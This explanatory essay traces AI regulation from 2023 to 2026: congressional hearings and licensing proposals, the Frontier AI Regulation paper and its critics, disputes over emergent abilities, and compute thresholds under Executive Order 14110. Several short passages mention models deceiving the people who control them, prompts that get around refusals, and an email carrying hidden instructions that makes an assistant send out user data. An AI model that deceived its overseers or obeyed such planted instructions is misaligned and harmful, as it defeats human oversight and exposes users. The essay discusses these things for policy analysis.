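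Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate specific uses of AI rather than "the technology itself". The strictest rules would apply where AI posed the greatest risk to people, and companies in those areas would have to assess its impact and test it for bias. Her approach was close to the European Commission's 2021 proposal. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the third witness, sided partly with Altman. He asked for a safety review before wide deployment, like the US drug regulator's, and for independent scientists to have access to the systems.

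Blumenthal and Hawley adopted licensing in a two-page framework for an AI law, published on 8 September. An independent body would license companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose AI models", with GPT-4 as the example. To keep a licence, a developer would have to test models before deployment, manage their risks and report incidents. Companies would also need a licence to develop models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, so the framework covered both general-purpose models and particular uses. The senators did not set a compute threshold. They went further than Altman's opening proposal by letting people sue AI companies for harm and by denying those companies the immunity that websites have from liability for what their users post.

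The framework arrived just before Congress's busiest week on AI. Congress held four hearings directly related to AI that week, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum with technology executives and other experts (Axios 2023). At one of the hearings, the president of Microsoft urged lawmakers to rein in AI, especially systems that control critical infrastructure (Roll Call). Yet the senators did not turn their framework into a bill that year. In a January 2024 review of the proposals before Congress, Lenhart wrote that the discussion there lacked the idea of approving AI systems before they reach the market, which is fair only if one leaves out the framework.

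### What the counts show

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, from the Stanford research institute HAI, has the broadest figures on legislators' attention to AI. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in the records of legislative sessions in 80 countries rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. The UK had the most in 2023, with 405, followed by the United States with 240. Members of the US Congress proposed 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023.

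A keyword search counts a passing reference the same as a three-hour debate, and the totals depend on which countries are in the sample. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* chapter from the following year gives only 1,557 mentions for 2023, in 75 countries. It also finds that mentions rose another 21% in 2024, so attention outlasted the first excitement.

Counts of American state bills vary even more. Stanford's team found 150 proposals in 2023, up from 61 the year before. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) cites a count of 191, more than five times the previous year's. All of these figures show a steep rise, but its exact size is uncertain.

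Legislators talked more about AI, but they did not pass more laws about it. Congress passed one of the 181 bills. In the 128 countries where Stanford's team counted legislation, the number of AI-related laws passed fell from 39 in 2022 to 28 in 2023, and only two of the 28 were mainly about AI. Some of this may be delay, since laws take time to pass. Still, the figures are better evidence that ChatGPT changed what legislators discussed than what they enacted.

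Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022 and again a year later, with just over 500 respondents each time. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, a much larger increase than among Democrats, who mostly agreed already. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having caused the rise, but comparing two surveys cannot rule out other causes, as Hatz and colleagues acknowledge. Local officials also don't write federal law, and 52% of them felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

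In Sweden, academics rather than party politicians seem to have steered the discussion of AI. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) reached this preliminary finding in *Setting the AI Agenda* by reading and hand-classifying opinion articles published in leading newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Academics can be expected to appear on opinion pages, so the finding may overstate their lead. But it fits the sequence in the United States, where researchers, campaigners and companies circulated proposals before the senators published theirs.

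### Who was ready

Leicht (2024), an AI policy specialist, writes in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that organisations worried about catastrophic risks from AI saw a policy window in late 2022 and worked hard to use it. Leicht thinks they asked for too much too early. They wanted rules for dangers that had mostly not appeared yet, such as models that could help someone carry out a large cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Companies would feel the cost of such rules at once, while the benefit would come later and might go unnoticed.

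Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had long funded research on catastrophic AI risk. The report raised the concern that its money was leading Congress to focus on those risks and on licensing, which could protect the leading companies from competitors. Horizon describes itself as non-partisan and says it takes no policy positions. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, had argued in a 2019 article with Allan Dafoe that harms without a culprit were getting too little attention, so the network's views were less uniform than the label "doomers" suggested.

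Politico reported similar connections in London, where people linked to effective altruism, a movement that has spent much of its money on preventing catastrophes, had gained influence over Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI plans. Such reporting shows who had access to officials, but it is weak evidence that those people changed officials' minds, because politicians often hire advisers who already agree with them.

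AI companies had more access to legislators than anyone else. In May 2023, Altman dined with lawmakers and showed them ChatGPT writing a speech for the House floor, according to Gulf News' *Why is US Congress racing to regulate AI*. Bloomberg Government's *What to Know in Washington* counted almost 50 researchers, advocates, officials and executives at hearings and briefings between May and the August recess, as well as hundreds of private meetings. In *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) use Kingdon's theory to argue that large technology companies now act in all three streams of policymaking (problems, policies and politics). They argue that the companies help define the problem, supply solutions and lobby for them, mainly in their own interest. Their later article, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), gives such companies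 the name in its title.

That may explain why companies were so prominent in 2023, but it cannot by itself explain why regulation came to target models. IBM, also a large technology company, argued against regulating models at the same hearing.

### The proposals that were already there

Lenhart complains that lawmakers "started from scratch" in 2023, even though Congress already had dozens of proposals relevant to generative AI. Schumer thought the new technology needed a more innovative process than public hearings.

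The older proposals covered much of what worried Blumenthal. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required companies to assess the effects of automated decisions. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, would have supervised this work and gained a 25-person technology bureau. A 2022 privacy bill would have limited the use of personal data and required assessments of how algorithms affect civil rights. Competition bills would have restrained the largest platforms, and another bill would have opened social media data to independent scrutiny. Other lawmakers preferred to leave AI to the agencies that already supervised medicine, schools or workplaces. Lenhart describes a possible hub-and-spokes compromise, in which one agency would set general requirements for testing and documentation and specialised agencies would deal with particular uses.

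When Hatz and colleagues combined their two surveys of local officials, they found majority support for these ideas: 80% favoured stricter data privacy rules, 58% stronger antitrust rules and 52% audits of hiring software for bias. But the privacy bill ran to 144 pages of compromises, which many new members of the responsible House committee had to learn. Each state privacy law also made it harder to agree on a national standard. These proposals had been debated long enough to attract opponents, while hardly anyone had yet organised against a licence for GPT-4's successors.

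The older bills also affected far more companies. A duty on everyone who uses AI to hire or lend would reach thousands of firms, each with a reason to lobby against it. The licence Altman proposed would have covered only a handful, including his own company. The people the older bills would have helped most were less able to lobby for them. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that public interest groups are short of money and have few formal ways to challenge how companies deploy AI, since most complaint procedures serve individuals.

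*Is technology governance changing*, a study of American AI policy using text analysis and time series, found that public discussion of AI in general, or of its role in innovation, appeared to influence policymakers. The study found no special influence on their attention to AI's social and ethical effects.

Outside Congress, rules on particular uses of AI did better. Hatz and colleagues recount that state legislatures passed laws in 2023 on AI in policing, on profiling and on deepfakes in political advertising. That July, New York City began enforcing a requirement to audit hiring software for bias. The American AI laws that came into force by the end of the year mostly regulated particular uses.

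On 29 March 2023 the British government published a white paper that promised to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself, with existing regulators applying general principles in their own sectors. By the end of June it had also set up a taskforce on foundation models, with £100 million of funding, and announced an international summit on AI safety. ChatGPT explains why ministers were busy with AI that spring, but not why they turned to models in June, since they already had it in mind when they chose to regulate uses in March. In July a group of researchers that included employees of the leading developers published the detailed argument for putting legal duties on the models themselves.

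## July 2023: the argument for regulating the model itself

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that the state should place duties on the companies that build the most capable models, not only on the people who use them. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies with a direct stake in such rules. Others came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. According to a note on the first page, individual authors may not agree with every claim, and their employers do not endorse the paper.

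"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Such a model might help a non-expert make a new biological weapon, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, produce disinformation tailored to each reader, or deceive the people trying to control it. The paper treats these dangers as a risk from the next generation of models, not from any in use in 2023.

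The harms in this definition come from misuse or accident. The paper cites an article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe for these two categories, but that article argues that they leave out structural risk. The paper addresses structural risk mainly by remarking that regulators should follow how capabilities interact with institutions and incentives, even though Jess Whittlestone, one of its six main contributors, had helped write the forum post that clarified the idea. Anderljung and colleagues leave other harms to other laws. They call frontier regulation one part of a broader set of policies and ask governments to deal urgently with the risks of existing systems too.

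### Why rules on uses would come too late

The argument rests on three problems, which the paper calls unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation.

Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error on its training task, known as the loss, will fall as they add computation and data. They are much worse at predicting when the model will gain a particular ability. Anderljung and colleagues give the examples of unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Models improved quite suddenly at both as they grew. Nobody can test for everything a general-purpose model might do, and people discover some abilities only after release. For example, users found that asking a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems. Customers can also fine-tune a model or connect it to a search engine, so it may be able to do more a year after its release than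 when the developer tested it.

Deployment safety is the difficulty of preventing harm once people are using the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in a harmless-looking email, so that an AI assistant reading the inbox sends the user's data to a stranger. Often the developer can't see what would make a request harmful, because a company writing to its staff and a propagandist running a disinformation campaign may want much the same persuasive text.

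The third problem is proliferation. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create at the time but far less to run, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, it gave only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 turning LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT, although, according to a footnote in the paper, such imitations seem to fall short of the original. Copying can also take much longer. Outside researchers needed about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins.

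Suppose that a model can help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and that nobody has noticed. A law on AI in medicine would bind a hospital that uses the model to read scans, but it wouldn't stop a man who has downloaded the leaked weights and runs them on rented computers. He works in no regulated sector and would ignore the law anyway. No regulator can recall the weights once he has them, so the state's last chance to deal with a known company was before the model got out. Because thieves can take the weights before a release, Anderljung and colleagues want duties to begin during development.

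This reasoning is most convincing for rare and very severe harms caused by people who hide from regulators. It is much less convincing for a bank that screens loan applicants, because the state knows who the bank is and can inspect it. The paper accepts that sector-specific rules can be valuable but argues that they would probably miss some of the most severe risks.

### From shared standards to a licence

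Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks for regulation. First, AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives would work out safety standards, which governments could later make binding. Second, regulators would need "visibility" into developers' work through compulsory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Third, governments would need to ensure that developers comply with the standards. Governments could start with voluntary certification, but Anderljung and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. A stronger system would let an authority investigate developers, name offenders publicly and fine them.

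The strongest version is a licence, which Sam Altman had asked the Senate for two months earlier. A licence to deploy a model would resemble the approval of a medicine, because the developer would have to show that it met the safety standards before selling widely. A licence to develop a model could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training starts. The paper's precedents for intervening so early include the special certificates that the United States requires for experimental aircraft and its programme for registering and inspecting people who hold dangerous pathogens.

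The authors did not recommend licences for the models of 2023, because they thought licensing might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also could not say exactly which models a law should cover. They called their definition too imprecise for regulatory use, partly because someone would have to judge whether a model was likely to be dangerous before knowing whether the law applied to it. In an appendix, they considered options including a compute threshold, with 10^26 FLOP as an example, but found none fully satisfying.

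Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, and Timothy Fist, one of the 24 authors, helped examine how the proposal would work in practice in a series of workshops that summer. They concluded that the government could already gain visibility into large models by setting up a register in which developers reported each model's training compute, test results and security practices. But Toner and Fist thought it was too early for licences or compulsory tests, because agencies lacked expertise and there was no agreed set of tests.

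### Why so much depends on testing

A regulator that supervises a use of AI can examine past outcomes, such as whom a bank refused or which patients the software misdiagnosed, but a model has no such record before release. A regulator supervising the model has to find out what it could do, mainly through dangerous-capability evaluations, which test for abilities that could cause severe harm. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to run these evaluations during and immediately after training, along with tests of whether the model reliably does what its developer intends, and want outside experts to check the results.

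The results would then decide how the developer may release the model. The paper describes four levels of risk, with an example of each:

| What the assessment finds | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but real uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Watch it closely, perhaps for a year, and limit who receives the weights |
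| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Add safeguards, such as checking customers' identities |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably control | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it secure, do not release it, and consider deleting it |

The tests would continue after release, perhaps in a lighter version every three months. Developers should also be able to withdraw a model quickly if it turns out to be more dangerous than they thought. They can do this when customers use the model over the internet, but not once anyone can download its weights.

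Unexpected capabilities are the main reason for testing models, but they are also a reason to distrust a reassuring result. A tester can prove that a model is able to write working attack software by getting it to do so, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt, and a customer might find the right one later.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the tests were at an early stage. Lawmakers also had to decide what counted as dangerous. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warned in November 2023 that there is no obvious or value-neutral way to turn "dangerous capabilities" into a working rule, and that doing so may not be technically feasible in some cases. Testing has improved since then, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still describes the science as not fully mature. The *International AI Safety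 Report 2026* identifies an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on standard tests don't reliably predict what a model will do in the real world.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the most fundamental objection in March 2024. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that most safety questions make no sense until someone specifies where and how people will use the model.

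Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a malicious link. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The danger is in the web page behind the link, and the model that writes the email has no access to that page. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails. Similarly, a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

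Cullen O'Keefe, one of the 24 authors, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that ruling out either entirely is unhelpful. This modest claim is enough to defend the 2023 paper, which had itself said that harm may depend almost entirely on context the developer cannot see.

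The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor still want experts to test models, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Both sides also want to measure how much danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. The phishing example is a good argument against expecting a model to detect bad intentions, but a weaker one against testing whether a model can break into a bank's network.

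Their example from biology has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information about pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard part for a terrorist was the laboratory work. By 2026, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, researchers had found that leading models surpassed PhD-level experts in helping to develop protocols for virology lab work. Even with good advice about a protocol, someone still has to obtain the materials and do the lab work to make a weapon.

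Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that people like to treat safety as a property of the model because it would make responsibility simple. A company would be liable only if its model failed to meet a safety guarantee. They think developers ought to bear some of the costs of misuse to society, but "legally speaking, we have no tool to enforce that". This comes close to the explanation that lawmakers chose to regulate models because the law had no ready tool for harms spread across society. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted policymakers to create that tool and, in the meantime, to require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

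### Could a government enforce a licence?

Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued against licensing in their 2023 piece *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Criminals would not apply for a licence, they argued, so the government would have to watch data centres for large training runs, which would become harder as training got cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition program to a given standard fell 44-fold. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that developers could train Falcon, one of the best open language models of mid-2023, for less than $1 million. A licence requirement would therefore help for "at most" a few years, until too many people could build a model of any given ability.

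Anderljung and colleagues agree that capabilities spread and that training a model of a given capability gets cheaper. But they think the most capable models of each period will probably still need enormous amounts of computation, so regulators will face only a few frontier developers even as older capabilities become common. They also want society to prepare for those older capabilities, for example by having DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. If millions of people could build frontier models, they write, regulators might have to concentrate on how models are used and on protection against dangerous uses.

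The two sides draw opposite conclusions from much the same fact. Rapid spread makes it urgent to act before release, but it also means that acting helps for less time. Whether a few years' delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with it. A software company can repair a flaw before attackers get a model that finds it, but delaying the spread of disinformation tools achieves little if nobody knows how to prepare for them.

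Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that US-style drug approval would fit frontier models poorly if lawmakers applied it simplistically. The product is hard to define, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the risks. Customers may also change an AI product after approval, whereas drug companies sell the same pill they tested.

American law seems to be a smaller obstacle. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the First Amendment may protect a model's algorithms or outputs to some degree, but it does not rule out regulation. An agency would still need legal authority to issue licences. The government would also have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because the Constitution requires fair procedures before the government takes that interest away.

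### Howard on concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Anderljung and colleagues thank for his feedback, turned his review of their proposal into a public reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), published on 10 July. He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose makers cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse them. He argues that a regulator who insists on such a guarantee will end up denying the public direct access to the model and letting them use it only through a restricted service, as ChatGPT's users do, while the company's employees keep full access.

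Howard argues that if AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing fear, this gap will itself be dangerous. A few companies could shape what people believe and could use their own models to build better ones, while everyone else would have strong reasons to steal the weights. The licensing board might become the most powerful body in the world, and therefore the one most worth capturing. Howard would rather regulate high-risk uses and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure such as a chemical laboratory. He expects that a broad community with full access to the models would find and counter threats better than a few companies would.

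Howard also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Anderljung and colleagues answer this well by pointing out that developers use models internally and let contractors test them before any release, and that a thief can copy a model as soon as it exists. Their answer on concentrated power is weaker. They list centralisation, government abuse and capture by industry among the dangers of their own proposal. They suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply, powers to stop companies abusing their dominance, and wide access to low-risk systems. None of these would give outsiders the full access to the strongest models that Howard wanted.

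Kapoor and Narayanan make the related complaint that if thousands of applications run on one company's model, they share its security flaws. Licensing could both concentrate the market and be unenforceable if start-ups obeyed the rules and criminals didn't, though it is harder to defend both objections together. Licensing also had support beyond the companies that stood to gain from it. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice backed a federal system of tiered licences, similar to the one Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed.

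### Do capabilities really appear suddenly?

The first of the paper's three problems draws on a claim that was already disputed. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody can predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, a model with 13 billion parameters got 8% of three-digit additions right, and one with 175 billion got 80%, according to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

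Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that such jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, its chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is p^L. For a five-token answer, as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of perfect answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Counting only perfect answers can therefore make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

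Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 and related models. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, they found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

Anderljung and colleagues respond in an appendix that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Even if a more gradual score would have predicted the jump, developers often don't know beforehand which one to use. Berti and colleagues add that partial credit can be misleading. A model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

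Later experiments, described in a survey by Berti and colleagues, support both sides. Zhao and others (2026) trained at least 200 small models at each size from different random starting points. Around the size at which an ability appeared, some runs learned the task and others failed. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but a developer who could afford only one large run would just see its model succeed or fail. Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them.

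Forecasting has also made some progress. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports predicting when individual language models would develop induction heads, small internal mechanisms that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. This is far from predicting whether a model could help with a weapon. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still finds that developers can predict overall loss before training but can't extrapolate individual capabilities in the same way, because these can change suddenly.

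Whichever side of this dispute is right, the rule would concern a model. If dangerous abilities grow smoothly, a good forecast would let a regulator act before training, which Anderljung and colleagues would welcome. If they appear suddenly, the regulator has to test the finished model. The argument would be weaker if developers could reliably predict what their models will be able to do, because lawmakers could then write narrower rules for the dangerous uses. As of 2026, developers can't do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes new capabilities as often difficult to predict, even for them.

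### Cyberattacks and the speed of copying

Anderljung and colleagues expected several dangers from the next generations of models, and the evidence is clearest for cyberattacks. In 2023 they could point only to models that helped people write and debug code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says that frontier models are increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example. It adds that some developers could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models.

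In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and let them use it to secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, which came about seven months earlier than the existing trend predicted, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

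The episode supports the case for testing a model before its general release, since Anthropic could restrict Mythos only because it knew what the model could do. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because much of the protection was meant to come from repairing software outside the model. The episode is also consistent with part of Howard's warning, since a private company decided who would have the tool, although no licensing law had given it that role.

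The evidence that models proliferate rapidly is less complete. LLaMA's weights spread quickly once they leaked, but nobody had to rebuild the model, so the leak doesn't show how long a rival would need to match a secret one. The paper says that others commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one or two years. Its few examples, which it describes as not necessarily typical, range from days to about two years.

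Anthropic itself was the first to widen access to models of Mythos's class. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). Anthropic could still control how the model handled requests, so this was not proliferation in the paper's sense. But organisations without early access to Mythos had only about two months to repair their software before the public could use a model of its class, and from then on they depended partly on Anthropic's safeguards.

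## October 2023: the US reporting rule and the counting of training compute

On 30 October 2023, less than four months after Anderljung and colleagues made their case for regulating frontier models, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It told the Commerce Department to make companies report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes this as the first working example of a compute threshold. The reports would give officials information they needed before they could regulate much else, but the order did not create the licence that Sam Altman and two senators had asked for.

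### What a state can see

The political scientist James Scott argued that modern states depend on making people and property legible to officials. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) applies this idea to AI. Early governments struggled to tax land when only the neighbours knew who farmed which field, so officials mapped the plots and recorded who owed tax on each. They also needed stable names for taxpayers. China imposed legal surnames from the fourth century BCE, and European governments later did the same. Governments now register cars, pesticides and securities for similar reasons.

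Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks governments could monitor AI well enough before ChatGPT. Banks used some programs to judge loan applicants and hospitals used others to detect tumours, and governments already knew about the banks and hospitals. General-purpose models were much harder to monitor. Nobody could list all their uses or explain why they behaved as they did, and companies built them in secret. A regulator can buy a car and crash it, but universities and public laboratories can't afford to rebuild a frontier model to experiment on it. Hadfield compares these models to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through the appliances that use it.

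In July 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for the largest models. Developers would confidentially disclose how much computation and data they had used, where the data came from, what tests they had run and what they knew about the model's risks. They wouldn't have to pass any test. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, as employers do if they don't check whether someone they hire may legally work. The government could then stop sales of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

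The group suggested an initial threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose it because the government knew least about models beyond that point, and they did not claim that danger began there. Such a registry can therefore be useful even if model size is a poor measure of risk, as long as developers can tell whether they have crossed the threshold.

### Counting the operations

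For each token in a language model's training data, a computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It then needs about four more per parameter to work out how the parameters should change. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the usual formula, in which C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens:

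C = 6 × N × D

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it has 405 billion parameters and that Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

C = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total. Another way to estimate it is to multiply the number of chips by how long they ran, their maximum speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they actually achieved. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. NVIDIA lists a maximum of 989 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit numbers Meta used. Each chip managed about 400 trillion, or 41%, partly because chips have to wait for data and for one another. The model card, reproduced on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, gives a total of 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model:

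(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds per hour) × (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second) ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about 17% higher than the first estimate. The formula leaves out some computation, such as comparing the tokens in a passage with one another, and NVIDIA's more detailed count for a passage of 8,192 tokens is about 9% higher than the formula's. The chip-hours may also include restarts and later stages of training. On either estimate, training Llama used roughly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and less than half the US threshold of 10^26. To cross the US threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed more than 41 trillion tokens.

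A developer can use the formula before training starts. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider compute unusually easy for outsiders to verify, because a cloud company can use the chip method without seeing the model or its data.

Outsiders without access to either set of figures have to estimate them. Epoch AI treats its "confident" estimates as accurate to within a factor of three, and its "speculative" ones, which include its estimate for GPT-4, as accurate to within a factor of about 31. For Llama's total, a factor of three in either direction would give a range of 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator might therefore be unable to determine, even from a confident estimate, whether a model had crossed the American threshold, and would have to get the number from the developer or its cloud provider.

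Parameter counts are a poor substitute for training compute because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the formula. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates that Trinity Large took roughly one thirtieth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, although the two models have about the same number of parameters.

| Model or threshold | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
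|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 13 billion active, of 400 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| EU threshold | | | 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| US threshold | | | 10^26 |

*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, converts the two thresholds into money. Clark assumed that H100 chips cost $2 an hour and added 50% for mistakes and failed runs. On his assumptions, the chip time would cost about $10 million for 10^25 FLOP and $104 million for 10^26. He also assumed 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers Meta used for Llama. Both thresholds count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. At $2 an hour, Llama's chip time would have cost about $62 million, rather than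 the $40 million that Clark's conversion suggests.

These thresholds measure the total number of operations used to train a model, but many accounts mistake them for speeds. In September 2024, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* said the American rule covered models trained on 10^26 operations "per second", and made the same mistake about the European one. Reaching that speed would take about 100 billion H100 chips. The abbreviations are easy to confuse, since "FLOPs" can mean several operations and "FLOPS" usually means operations per second. Heim and Koessler use "FLOP" for the total and "FLOP/s" for the speed.

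### What companies had to report

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) targeted what it called dual-use foundation models. It defined these as models that are trained on broad data, generally without human labels, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in many contexts. A model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards meant to keep users from these abilities. The definition therefore treated the danger as a property of the trained model, an idea that Narayanan and Kapoor attacked five months later.

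A company can't know before training a model whether it will meet this definition. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for the reporting duty. Until then, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. The definition was based on danger, but companies could apply the interim test just by counting operations, as one would expect if legibility drove the choice of trigger.

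The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because specialised biology models are much smaller. Heim and Koessler doubted that the threshold suited all of these models. Tools that predict protein structures, for example, take about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so many more organisations can build them. Data quality also matters more for these tools, and there was little research on how their abilities grow with compute.

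Companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or that showed they intended to, had to report:

- their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and what the company had done in response.

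The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on red-teaming. In the meantime, companies had to report any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. They didn't have to run such tests, but Heim and Koessler thought companies would feel strong pressure to do so, because a report without results would make them look irresponsible.

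Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and capacity. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second for machines in a single data centre with fast connections between them. A cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at Llama's utilisation. Reaching the threshold would take roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speeds, while Meta's training cluster had about 24,000. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models with potential for cyberattacks. The administration chose to count both hardware and models, so ease of counting alone doesn't explain why later laws concentrated on models.

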